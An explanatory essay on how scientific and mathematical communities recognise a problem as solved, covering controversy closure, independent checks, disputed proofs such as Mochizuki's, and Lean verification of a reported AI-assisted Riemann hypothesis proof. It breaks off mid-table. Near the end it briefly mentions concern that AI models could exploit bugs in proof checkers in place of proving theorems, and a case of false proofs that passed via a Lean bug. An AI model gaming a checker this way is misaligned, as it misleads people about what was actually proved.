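# How scientific and engineering communities recognise that a technical problem has been solved

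## What it means for a problem to be recognised as solved

Expert communities have several ways of deciding that a technical problem is solved. Mathematicians read a proof line by line, physicists wait for a second laboratory to get the same result, and an aviation authority issues a certificate. Philosophers and sociologists of science have studied these decisions since the 1970s, mostly by examining controversies, because people in a dispute have to state the standards they otherwise apply without comment.

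A problem can be solved, believed solved by a community, or declared solved by an institution, and any one of these can hold without the others. False acceptance means treating a problem as solved when it is not. For example, the 1926 Nobel Prize in medicine went to the Danish pathologist Johannes Fibiger, who believed he had shown that a parasitic worm causes stomach cancer in rats, but later researchers found that it does not. False rejection means refusing or failing to recognise a correct solution. Alfred Wegener argued from 1912 that the continents move, but most geologists refused to believe him until the 1960s.

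An acceptance criterion is the stated condition that a proposed solution must meet to count as a solution. Closure is the end of active dispute in a community over whether a problem is solved, even if the verdict is wrong. In *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (Beauchamp, 1987), the philosopher Tom Beauchamp insists that closure is an outcome, the end of a controversy, and that a controversy can end while the verdict is still far from the truth.

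Acceptance criteria are harder to write than they seem. In *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, Vallverdú (2005) follows the argument over the safety of saccharin, the first synthetic sweetener. It was discovered in 1878, and scientists were still disputing its safety at the end of the twentieth century. The question "Is saccharin safe?" was underspecified because the product's impurities depended on how it was made. One manufacturing process left up to 31 different impurities and another left 23, and when the argument turned to cancer, some researchers blamed one of the impurities. A toxicologist who reported on "saccharin" without naming the process had therefore said little. Researchers do not yet agree on any acceptance criterion for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are very capable.

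### How disputes end

Classifications of how controversies end usually start from *Scientific Controversies* (Engelhardt and Caplan, 1987), a volume of essays from a project that ran from 1978 to 1982 and involved more than thirty scholars. Its main case studies were public disputes over whether Laetrile works against cancer, whether homosexuality is a disease, how to set workplace safety standards, and whether to use nuclear power.

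One of the contributors, the philosopher Ernan McMullin, began with what has to exist before anything can end. On his definition, which Vallverdú quotes, there is a scientific controversy only where substantial parts of the scientific community see merit on both sides of a public disagreement. A controversy is thus a historical event with a place and a date, and one lone objector does not keep it going. McMullin then distinguished three endings. In resolution, evidence and argument settle the matter. In what he called closure, something else does, such as a new law or a court's ruling. In abandonment the participants drop the question, or die. (His "closure" is narrower than the sense defined above, which covers all three.)

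Beauchamp's list has five kinds:

- Sound argument closure comes when one side produces an argument that settles the question. Continental drift is the textbook example: in the 1960s magnetic surveys of the ocean floor gave geologists evidence of movement that few of them could explain away.
- Consensus closure comes when the participants agree that the results in hand are good enough, although nobody has a decisive argument. Dental researchers accepted fluoridation of drinking water largely on trials that compared tooth decay in fluoridated and unfluoridated cities. A few critics pointed to flaws in the trials, and the field moved on without them.
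- Procedural closure comes when people complete a procedure that they laid down beforehand for ending the dispute. The American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder by a vote of its trustees in 1973, which a ballot of the members upheld the following year.
- Natural death closure is McMullin's abandonment under another name.
- Negotiation closure comes when the parties settle on an ending that each can live with. A limit on benzene in factory air can come about in this way, if employers, unions and regulators bargain over a number that the toxicology alone does not fix.

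Vallverdú's example of abandonment is the dispute between Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who held that the nervous system consists of separate cells, and Camillo Golgi, who held that it is one continuous network. The example is awkward because, although the two men died unreconciled, anatomists kept investigating, and in the 1950s they saw the gaps between the cells with electron microscopes. The same episode may therefore count as abandoned or as settled by evidence, depending on when the historian's account ends.

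Vallverdú considers McMullin's scheme a useful introduction but too simple for real cases, and he adds his own category, "mimetic" closure, in which a regulator in one country adopts the finding of a prestigious agency elsewhere, typically the US Food and Drug Administration, without checking it. Several regulators may then declare a question settled on the basis of a single investigation, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than if each had investigated independently. Vallverdú also reports the sociologist Allan Mazur's view that a public controversy ends once the authorities settle on a policy, even if scientists are still arguing.

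### Where the standard comes from

These lists classify endings after the event, but they do not explain how a community comes to share a sense of what a good enough answer looks like. Thomas Kuhn's explanation, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), was the paradigm. In its narrower sense, a paradigm is a concrete piece of successful research that others take as a model. A student who works through Newton's treatment of planetary orbits learns some physics, and also learns which other problems resemble that one and what form their answers must take. Kuhn called the work that follows "normal science" and compared it to solving puzzles. The paradigm sets the criterion for an acceptable solution, so specialists can agree quickly that a puzzle is solved. When a puzzle remains unsolved, they tend at first to blame the person working on it rather than the theory.

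Critics worried that a group that judges its work by its own model answers could be wrong together for a long time. *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970) contains an essay by Kuhn and replies to it, including John Watkins's "Against 'Normal Science'" and Karl Popper's "Normal Science and its Dangers". In *Normal Science*, Schindler defends Kuhn, arguing that the paradigm's record justifies normal scientists' commitment to it and that nothing in Kuhn's text makes them dogmatic. Even if Schindler is right, a justified commitment can still be mistaken, and the people who hold it are badly placed to notice.

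According to the French sociologist Bruno Latour, each side in a controversy gathers allies, including instruments, funders, journals, industries, and earlier controversies that nobody wants to reopen. The controversy closes when one side has so many allies that keeping the question open would take more money and intellectual effort than dissenters can supply. For example, a chemist who doubts a published measurement can contest the sample. If that fails, she must contest the spectrometer and then the physics on which its makers relied, which requires a laboratory of her own, and at some point she stops. Latour's account also applies when a community accepts a false claim, because a critic who is right will also give up if dissent takes too much money and effort.

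Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker applied the idea of closure to technology, where the same object can solve different problems for different groups. Their best-known case is the bicycle of the late nineteenth century. John Boyd Dunlop's air tyre was meant to reduce vibration, but racing cyclists did not think vibration was much of a problem, and many people found the tyre ugly and faintly ridiculous. Then riders began winning races on it. The dispute ended because the tyre had become a way to go faster, without anyone having persuaded the racers that vibration mattered. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem. They also describe rhetorical closure, in which a group comes to see a problem as solved because somebody has told it so. For example, the makers of one high-wheeled bicycle advertised it as almost perfectly safe.

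Vallverdú includes redefinition in his list but thinks it useful only for limited and very specialised disputes. That seems too narrow. In any field where the original problem is hard and a related one is easier, redefinition can easily lead people to accept the original as solved when it is not, because they remember that "the problem" was solved and forget which one.

### Evidence or social process

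Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards, whose classification Vallverdú reports, distinguish four approaches to the study of controversies, two of which disagree about whether disputes end because of the evidence or because of what people do to one another. On the "positivist" approach, a decisive scientific argument ends the dispute. On the "constructivist" approach, scientific knowledge is entirely a social product. Martin and Richards class Engelhardt and Caplan as positivists. The label fits the two editors loosely at best, since they write in their volume's *Preface* (1987) that "more than purely knowledge-directed concerns" shape scientific controversies generally, and they name continental drift as a case.

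Positivists and constructivists interpret the dispute over vitamin C and cancer differently. From the 1970s the chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that vitamin C doses of ten grams a day or more could control cancer or relieve its effects. Cancer specialists at the Mayo Clinic ran two randomised trials, published in 1979 and 1985, and found no benefit. Positivists hold that the trials settled the scientific question and that only Pauling's refusal to give up remains to be explained. Constructivists reply that the Mayo researchers designed the trials around their own view of how a cancer drug ought to work, and that the matter ended for the profession because Pauling lost his platform and nobody would run another trial of a treatment that had officially failed.

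Each reading gets something right. If evidence did no work, it would be hard to explain why rivals with opposed interests so often end up in the same place, or why verdicts reached in one country usually survive testing in another. The constructivists do better on timing, on whose objections count, and on the moment at which people stop paying for further tests. They also have a methodological rule that deserves to outlive the rest of the quarrel, which is to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. A community on the point of false acceptance has no inner signal that this time is different. It has passed checks, persuaded colleagues and tired out its critics, exactly as it would have done with a correct solution. (Replication offers only partial relief, because of a circularity that sociologists call the experimenter's regress.)

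*The structure of scientific controversies* (Pirozelli, 2021) argues that Kuhn explained separately why an individual scientist chooses a theory and how a whole community comes to agree on it, two questions that philosophers tend to treat as one. Individuals choose by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but they weigh these criteria differently, so equally competent scientists with the same evidence can disagree. Agreement then spreads through new evidence at each step. A few scientists adopt the new theory early and work with it. If the work goes well, it produces evidence that persuades colleagues with somewhat more demanding standards, whose own work persuades others. The differences between scientists explain why the change takes years and why a few never accept the new theory, as Joseph Priestley never accepted the oxygen theory of combustion.

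In the 1830s, British geologists disagreed about the age of certain rocks in Devon. Surviving letters and notes let a historian follow the argument, at some points day by day. They show about a dozen leading geologists converging on one interpretation, while a couple of marginal figures disagreed with it and with each other. All parties used each new piece of evidence to support their own case, and in doing so they arrived at an answer that nobody had held at the start. It is hard to see how to explain this outcome without both the evidence and the social process.

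### What a passed check is worth

Communities usually rely on checks before they accept a problem as solved, but a claim that passes a fairly accurate check can still be more likely wrong than right. For example, if 1% of the claimed solutions to a famous problem are correct, then 10,000 claims include 100 correct ones and 9,900 wrong ones. A check that passes 95% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones would pass 95 of the correct claims and 495 of the wrong ones. If the community accepted every claim that passed, only 95 of the 590 it accepted, or about 16%, would be correct. This happens because wrong claims are so much more common at the start that the small share that pass outnumber the correct ones.

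A second check with the same error rates changes how confident we can be in a claim, provided that the two checks are independent. This means that a wrong claim that passed the first check is no more likely than any other wrong claim to pass the second.

| Stage | Correct claims left | Wrong claims left | Chance that a remaining claim is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
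| After one check | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| After a second, independent check | about 90 | about 25 | 78% |
| After a second check that misses half of the remaining errors | about 90 | about 248 | 27% |

Odds give the same result more quickly. The odds that a claim is correct start at 1 to 99. One pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.05, which is 19, and two independent passes multiply them by 361, giving odds of 361 to 99. Requiring both passes also rejects more correct solutions, about ten of the hundred instead of the five rejected by a single check.

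The last row of the table drops the assumption that the two checks are independent. It assumes that neither check can detect a certain type of error, and that half of the 495 wrong claims that passed the first check contain it. Passing the second check now multiplies the odds that a claim is correct by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 instead of 19, so the probability rises only from 16% to 27%. If the second check merely duplicates the first, the same 95 correct and 495 wrong claims pass again, and the probability stays at 16%.

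Separate checkers can easily share a blind spot. Two laboratories may buy the same contaminated reagent, and two referees may have learned the same false lemma from the same textbook. Scientific training tends to produce shared blind spots because, on Pirozelli's reading of Kuhn, a narrow and rigid education makes specialists judge alike. In the extreme case, mimetic closure, ten agencies may copy one agency's finding when only that agency has checked it.

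## Checking a mathematical proof by reading it

Mathematicians mostly check a proof by reading it. In principle, someone could check it more strictly by writing out every inference in a formal language and confirming that each one follows a fixed rule, but this takes far too long by hand. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) cites an estimate that a formal demonstration of a single conjecture by Srinivasa Ramanujan would take about two thousand pages, with set theory and elementary analysis assumed. A published proof leaves out most of these steps, and readers have to supply them from what they already know, so the quality of the check depends a great deal on who reads the proof.

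### From the blackboard to the textbook

De Millo and colleagues, computer scientists who thought that formal verification of software would fail, argued their case by describing how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. In their account, a mathematician with a new proof explains it to colleagues at a blackboard or over the telephone. If nobody finds it exciting or believable, a sensible mathematician reconsiders it, and otherwise circulates a draft. Today the draft is usually a preprint, a paper posted on a public server before any journal has reviewed it.

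Seminars start at about the same time, and they are efficient because specialists can stop the speaker at the step they doubt. The topologist Thurston wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that one specialist can often explain a major new proof to another in minutes, while an audience from the same subfield needs an hour and a reader of the paper needs hours or days.

The author also submits the paper to a journal, whose editor asks one or more specialists to referee it. Referees are normally anonymous and unpaid. They advise on whether the proof is right and whether the result is new and interesting. They may take more than a year to referee a long paper.

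If a theorem matters, other mathematicians keep working on it after publication. They restate the proof in their own terms, look for shorter proofs, extend the result and use it to prove other theorems. Carl Friedrich Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers, and by 1979 there were more than fifty. When Paul Cohen introduced a technique called forcing into set theory in the 1960s, hardly anyone could follow him. Others then restated it in algebraic terms and connected it with more familiar logic, and graduate students now learn it routinely.

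This later work is probably a better check than refereeing. Anyone who generalises a theorem has to find out what each assumption is for. A second proof by a different method is unlikely to contain the same mistake as the first, so it comes close to the independent second check in the table above. But mathematicians only do this work for theorems that interest them. Stanislaw Ulam estimated that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, and according to De Millo and colleagues, everyone ignored most of them. A theorem that nobody uses may have had only two or three careful readers.

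Careful readers can also miss an error they know is there. De Millo and colleagues describe two teams of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object, so at least one proof had to be wrong. The teams exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's, though both had every reason to look for one. A third team later obtained the American result by another proof, and the Japanese team went back to reconsider the question.

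### Understanding and the referee's report

A referee's approval counts for less within a field than outsiders might expect. As a graduate student, Thurston found that some published theorems were generally known to be false, while specialists relied on other results that had no written source. When he doubted one of these unwritten results, he asked around, and people could either prove it or send him to someone who could. The knowledge was in the minds of the people who worked on the subject, and the papers supported it.

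William Thurston argued in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" that people are poor at checking whether an argument is formally correct but good at sensing where it might be weak. An expert who grasps the idea of a proof knows roughly what each part should prove, and slows down when a part proves something else. She can also answer questions that the paper does not address. Everyone else learns from a referee's report only that one or two people read the proof and were satisfied.

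This kind of understanding is hard to transfer. Thurston proved a large part of his geometrization conjecture, a scheme for breaking three-dimensional shapes into standard pieces, when few topologists knew the geometry it relied on. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour's lecture to explain them to analysts. The reverse was true for other parts. He mailed notes to about 1,200 people over several years until enough of them could work with the ideas.

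Thurston had a personal stake in the argument. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote his essay often forget that he was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his geometrization work as an example of insight with too little published proof. Jaffe and Quinn complained in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that he had moved the discussion away from the written record, which they took to be the ultimate goal of proof. One of Thurston's own stories supports them, because it shows how a community can lose proofs that it relies on its members to remember. He had earlier proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, another topic in geometry, and written them up in a style that few newcomers could follow. People left the field, and by 1994 he thought that hardly anyone still understood it as well as its researchers once had.

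### Kempe's map and Wiles's gap

In 1879 the English barrister and mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map on which bordering countries must differ. Every such map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe set that country aside, assumed the rest of the map was already coloured, and then put the country back. If its neighbours used only three colours, the fourth was free. If they used all four, he freed one by starting from, for example, a red neighbour and swapping red and green throughout the connected patch of red and green countries containing it.

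A single colour swap is always enough for a country with four neighbours, but for a country with five, Kempe sometimes needed two. He correctly showed that each swap was possible on its own. In 1890 Percy Heawood produced a map on which the two swaps interfere, so that two bordering countries end up the same colour. A reader who checked each swap separately would not have found this error.

Mathematicians accepted Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years. The theorem turned out to be true, and the computer-assisted proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976 used Kempe's method of swapping colours. But mathematicians in the 1880s were still wrong to consider the problem solved, because the problem was to prove the theorem and nobody had.

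Readers caught the error in Andrew Wiles's proof much sooner. In June 1993 Wiles announced in Cambridge that he had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Thurston illustrated his view with this case in his essay, which reached its journal that October. He wrote that experts had quickly come to believe the proof because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details.

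One of the referees, Nicholas Katz, found a step in Wiles's proof that he could not justify. Wiles needed an upper limit on the size of a certain algebraic object, and his construction did not provide one in the cases that mattered. He made the problem public in December 1993. In September 1994, working with his former student Richard Taylor, he got around it by returning to an approach he had abandoned. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the repaired proof in 1995.

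The example supports Thurston less well than he could have known. The experts were right about the strategy, but they would have been about as confident if the gap had been impossible to fix. The gap was found only because a referee worked through the manuscript line by line and wrote to the author whenever he got stuck. Repairing the proof then took the kind of understanding Thurston had in mind.

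### When the proof is too long

Line-by-line reading works less well as proofs get longer. Suppose one step in every 10,000 contains a fault that readers miss, and the faults are independent. A proof of 100 steps then has a 99% chance of being sound, but a proof of 10,000 steps has about a 37% chance. De Millo and colleagues report that some mathematicians had concluded by the 1970s that a very long proof can only be probably correct.

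The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined some 300 pages of text with large computer calculations, and the *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of the calculations. The journal still published the paper in 2005.

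Their 99% expressed how sure they felt. They had no stock of similar proofs from which to work out how often such a feeling is right. In most sciences that degree of confidence would be ample, but it did not satisfy Hales, who organised a formal verification by computer that his team finished in 2014. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis claimed in November 2026 is far too long for people to check by reading. *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben* (Garud, 2026) reports that it would fill more than 250,000 pages if someone wrote it out for people.

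### The abc conjecture

Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture is short enough to read, but it contains one step that most specialists who have tried cannot follow. The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the only primes that divide the three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30. The conjecture is that for any ε greater than zero, only finitely many such triples have c greater than d^(1+ε).

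In August 2012, Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted four papers that totalled more than 500 pages and depended on his own theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). Three months later, the mathematician O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that it was up to Mochizuki to convince other mathematicians. In her view, someone who has convinced only himself does not yet have a proof, and others have no duty to work through his argument, though it would be kind of them to try.

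Peter Scholze of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt did try to check Mochizuki's claimed proof, and spent a week with him in Kyoto in March 2018. They objected to the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, where the crucial inequality appears. Mochizuki's method measures sizes in several copies of the same number system and then compares them. Scholze and Stix wrote down explicitly how to match the copies with one another and found that the matchings disagree, as if someone had changed pounds into dollars, dollars into yen and yen back into pounds at fixed rates and ended up with a different sum. A correction factor removes the disagreement, but it must be so large that the resulting inequality is too weak to imply the conjecture.

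Mochizuki (2018), in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)*, replied that Scholze and Stix supported very strong assertions with only vague doubts, not rigorous proofs. He argued that the mathematical mismatch arises only if one merges structures that his theory keeps apart. His ally Ivan Fesenko added that the sceptics had not put in the two years of continuous study that the theory demands. The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit reported and dismissed Fesenko's argument in his blog post *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof*.

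Fesenko's point has some merit if acceptance depends on understanding, since people who do not understand a theory are poor judges of it. But the same argument would protect any sufficiently long theory from criticism. The critics had also narrowed their doubts to one step, and someone who understands a step can normally explain it to specialists in related areas, as Thurston did with his notes.

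In 2021 *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, a journal run by Mochizuki's own institute, published the papers. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. The referees' approval did not settle whether the conjecture had been proved. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, a 2026 report from Kyoto, found that much of the field still regards the conjecture as open and that hardly any expert will discuss it. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician there, is organising an international research year for 2027 and 2028 to get people in the wider area talking again.

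The most careful recent examination comes from Project LANA, a group based at ZEN University in Japan that is trying to put IUT into a form a computer can check. Its leader, Fumiharu Kato, had earlier written a popular book about the theory, so the group is unlikely to be hostile to it. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), an interim report in July found that many members could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. The project suspended judgment on whether the proof has a gap there or the members had failed to understand it.

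Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concluded that LANA had found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had said it was, and that the journal's refereeing had failed. A reader of his blog objected, quoting passages in which the LANA members say that the mismatch does not by itself defeat Mochizuki's intended strategy. In their reconstruction, the inequality depends on a different compatibility claim, which is not obviously false but which they cannot prove. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, argues that Mochizuki never established that the many distinct structures he compares exist, and that Scholze and Stix were wrong to infer that they cannot exist.

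Scholze and Stix may therefore have been wrong about why the step fails, or even about whether anyone could repair it. That would not help Mochizuki much, because a proof with a missing step is incomplete whatever the reason. He has since begun to write the disputed passage in the language of a proof assistant. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents this as a way to communicate the argument as well as verify it.

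### The Clay rules and Perelman's proof

Most fields of mathematics have no official who announces that a problem is solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, needed a formal way to recognise solutions when it offered a million dollars for each of seven famous problems in May 2000. Arthur Jaffe, its president at the time, had argued with Thurston about the written record a few years before. His *The Millennium Grand Challenge in Mathematics* (2006) explains that the institute required publication so that expert colleagues would have reviewed the work first. It added a two-year wait so that mathematicians at large could accept the solution before the institute asked for expert opinions.

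The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out the current rules, which the directors approved in September 2018. Nobody can submit a solution directly to the institute. A solution must first appear in a "Qualifying Outlet", normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, survive at least two years of rigorous examination, and win general acceptance among mathematicians around the world. The institute judges acceptance at its own discretion and may consider independent publications about the solution, conferences that discuss it, and awards. After a solution has met all these conditions, the institute decides whether to appoint a special committee of at least three people, two of them experts on the problem, to examine it in detail.

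Some of the three conditions are much harder to meet than others. Kempe's proof would have met all of them by 1881, because two years was too short a time for anyone to find its error. Mochizuki's papers, which do not concern a Clay problem, met the first condition in 2021 and the two-year requirement in 2023, but they still lacked general acceptance. General acceptance is also the hardest condition to measure, and some of the permitted evidence is weak, since a prize committee may honour a proof because it won an earlier prize, without reading it again. The special committee partly guards against that.

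The Clay Mathematics Institute can reconsider a refusal after a further two years if new information comes to light, but its rules contain no procedure for taking a prize back. It therefore makes sense for the institute to be slow, and its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), issued after reports that another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, calls the process "deliberately unhurried".

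So far the institute has awarded one prize, for the Poincaré conjecture. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether it must be possible to stretch and bend a finite three-dimensional shape without edges into a sphere if every loop in the shape can shrink to a point. In the 1980s Richard Hamilton began working on the question with Ricci flow, an equation that evens out the curvature of a shape much as heat evens out in a metal bar. He got stuck because the flow can pinch a shape until it develops singularities, points where the equation breaks down. In three preprints posted in 2002 and 2003, Grigoriy Perelman showed that the singularities come in only a few kinds, that one can cut them out and restart the flow, and that they cannot accumulate so fast that the process stalls.

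Perelman wrote very briefly and never sent the preprints to a journal. Jaffe had foreseen that an author might publish his own work or leave it incomplete, and had left such cases to a future advisory board. Other people's work made it possible to check the proof. Perelman lectured on it in the United States in 2003 and answered questions, and specialists in Ricci flow already knew the language he was using. According to Science News' *Million-dollar math prize awarded, but not necessarily accepted*, dozens of mathematicians spent several years filling in the details and produced several book-length accounts. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott wrote one, and John Morgan and Gang Tian another. They found passages that were incomplete or slightly wrong, but they could correct all of them with Perelman's own methods.

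Mochizuki's preprints, like Perelman's, were difficult, and he too bypassed the usual route at first, but no group outside his circle has written out his argument in a form that other specialists accept. Several groups had done this for Perelman's proof by 2006, when the International Mathematical Union offered him a Fields Medal. The Clay Mathematics Institute (2010) awarded him its prize in March 2010, after review by a special committee that included Wiles, then by the scientific advisory board and finally by the directors. Perelman declined both awards.

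## Checking a proof by computer

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write a proof so that a computer can check every step. A computer can check millions of elementary inferences in minutes, which makes fully formal proofs practical. The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct. Lean's users share Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked and that new proofs can build on.

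### From a statement to a checked proof

Lean treats a statement as a description of a kind of object, and a proof as a program that constructs an object of that kind. For example, a proof of "if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true" is a small program that takes a pair, a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns it in the opposite order. The computer checks the proof by confirming that the program always returns a proof of B followed by a proof of A, whatever A and B are about. Longer proofs are programs that call shorter ones.

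Nobody writes out a serious proof at this level of detail. A mathematician types a short command, such as one to simplify an expression, and a large program called the elaborator works out the individual steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks those steps against a fixed list of rules. Even many bugs in the elaborator do no harm as long as the kernel rejects the bad steps. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor who can check that a company's accounts balance without knowing its business.

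Lean also lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the file still compiles, normally with a warning. Users can find these gaps by having Lean list the unproved assumptions behind a theorem, but Lean does not do this automatically. Rute (2025) opened a discussion, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, about how Lean's users should treat contentious claims. Another participant recalled a case from that April, in which some of the proofs in a paper on DeepSeek's theorem-proving model turned out to be false. They relied on a bug in an older version of Lean that sometimes let a failed search for a proof pass as a finished one. Lean gave no warning when this happened, but listing the assumptions would have exposed the false proofs.

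The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. As Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026), Lean's developers therefore advise users to export an important proof as a plain file of elementary steps and run that file through several checkers written by different people. The developers hope that a bug in one checker will be absent from the others.

### Flyspeck

In January 2003, Thomas Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to formally verify his proof of the Kepler conjecture. He finished it in August 2014, using two other proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. His team had to turn the written argument into code step by step. Each answer from the proof's computer calculations also had to come with a proof that a kernel could check, whereas people ordinarily trust the program that produced the answer.

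Flyspeck took more than eleven years, and Hales understood his proof before the project began. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He knew how the argument was meant to go but did not entirely trust it. According to a slide deck from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections, and simplified it, without fully understanding it.

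AI has since made formal verification take much less work. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives instructions that he says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results. AI systems can also write both the argument and the formal proof, so an argument may be formalised before anyone understands it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

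In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. The sum converges only for some values of s, but mathematicians can extend the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function has easily found "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all the remaining zeros have real part ½. Their positions determine how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from the usual estimate.

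On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he had worked for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He steered the research towards certain approaches, and he said Claude far surpassed him in the final stages.

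The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof against four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published that post on 12 November, before Alpöge's announcement. It was about 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October, many of them with Lean code.

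The first criterion is that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended theorem, which excludes a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but lets a, b and c be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because a statement does not have to be true to compile.

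For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities used a statement that was already in Mathlib. It fits on one line: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because a function in Lean must return a value everywhere, and ζ has no value at 1. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier, so nobody had worded it to suit Alpöge's proof.

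This criterion is much harder to meet when the statement is long. Buzzard describes a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay problems, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That argument is reasonable for a theorem mathematicians already accept, since a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false. It is weak for an open problem, because a wrong definition might just as well have made the problem easy.

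The second criterion is that the library compiles, which excludes broken or incomplete code. This can be hard to check when the library is large. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could say nothing about the work until he had seen it compile, and was given temporary access to a 96-core machine. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library and obtained the same exported proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement.

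The third criterion is that the code proves the statement in question. A library can compile without errors but prove something other than what the theorem's name suggests. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have a proof, points out that an author can redefine the natural numbers so that a theorem looks like Fermat's but means something else. To rule this out, the communities put the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Sutherland also found that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. He found too that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden "sorry" because it would have appeared among the theorem's assumptions.

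The fourth criterion is that the proof is valid, which rules out a false proof that passes because of a flaw in Lean itself. This became a concern during 2026, when AI models got very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people wondered whether an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner writes that he had not yet seen one do so unless somebody asked it to. The communities ran their checkers on the exported file, which is only data, so malicious code in Alpöge's original files could not interfere.

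### What a verified checker adds

Several checkers can miss the same error, just as several referees can. Suppose three checkers each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular false proof. The chance that all three accept it is then one in a billion. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a flaw in Lean's underlying logic leads all three to accept the proof, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 10,000, and adding a fourth checker that uses the same logic would barely reduce it.

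Joachim Breitner built con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own consistency, to deal with this problem. The proof establishes that any body of mathematics con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, and so cannot contain a contradiction unless set theory does. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, this eliminates programming mistakes in the kernel as a source of error and answers doubts about whether Lean's logic is sound.

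Users still have to trust the compiler and the other software that runs con-leche. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A compiler bug that affects con-leche is unlikely to affect con-ron as well.

| Checker | Proved consistent? | Result on the Riemann proof by 22:05 UTC on 20 November |
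|---|---|---|
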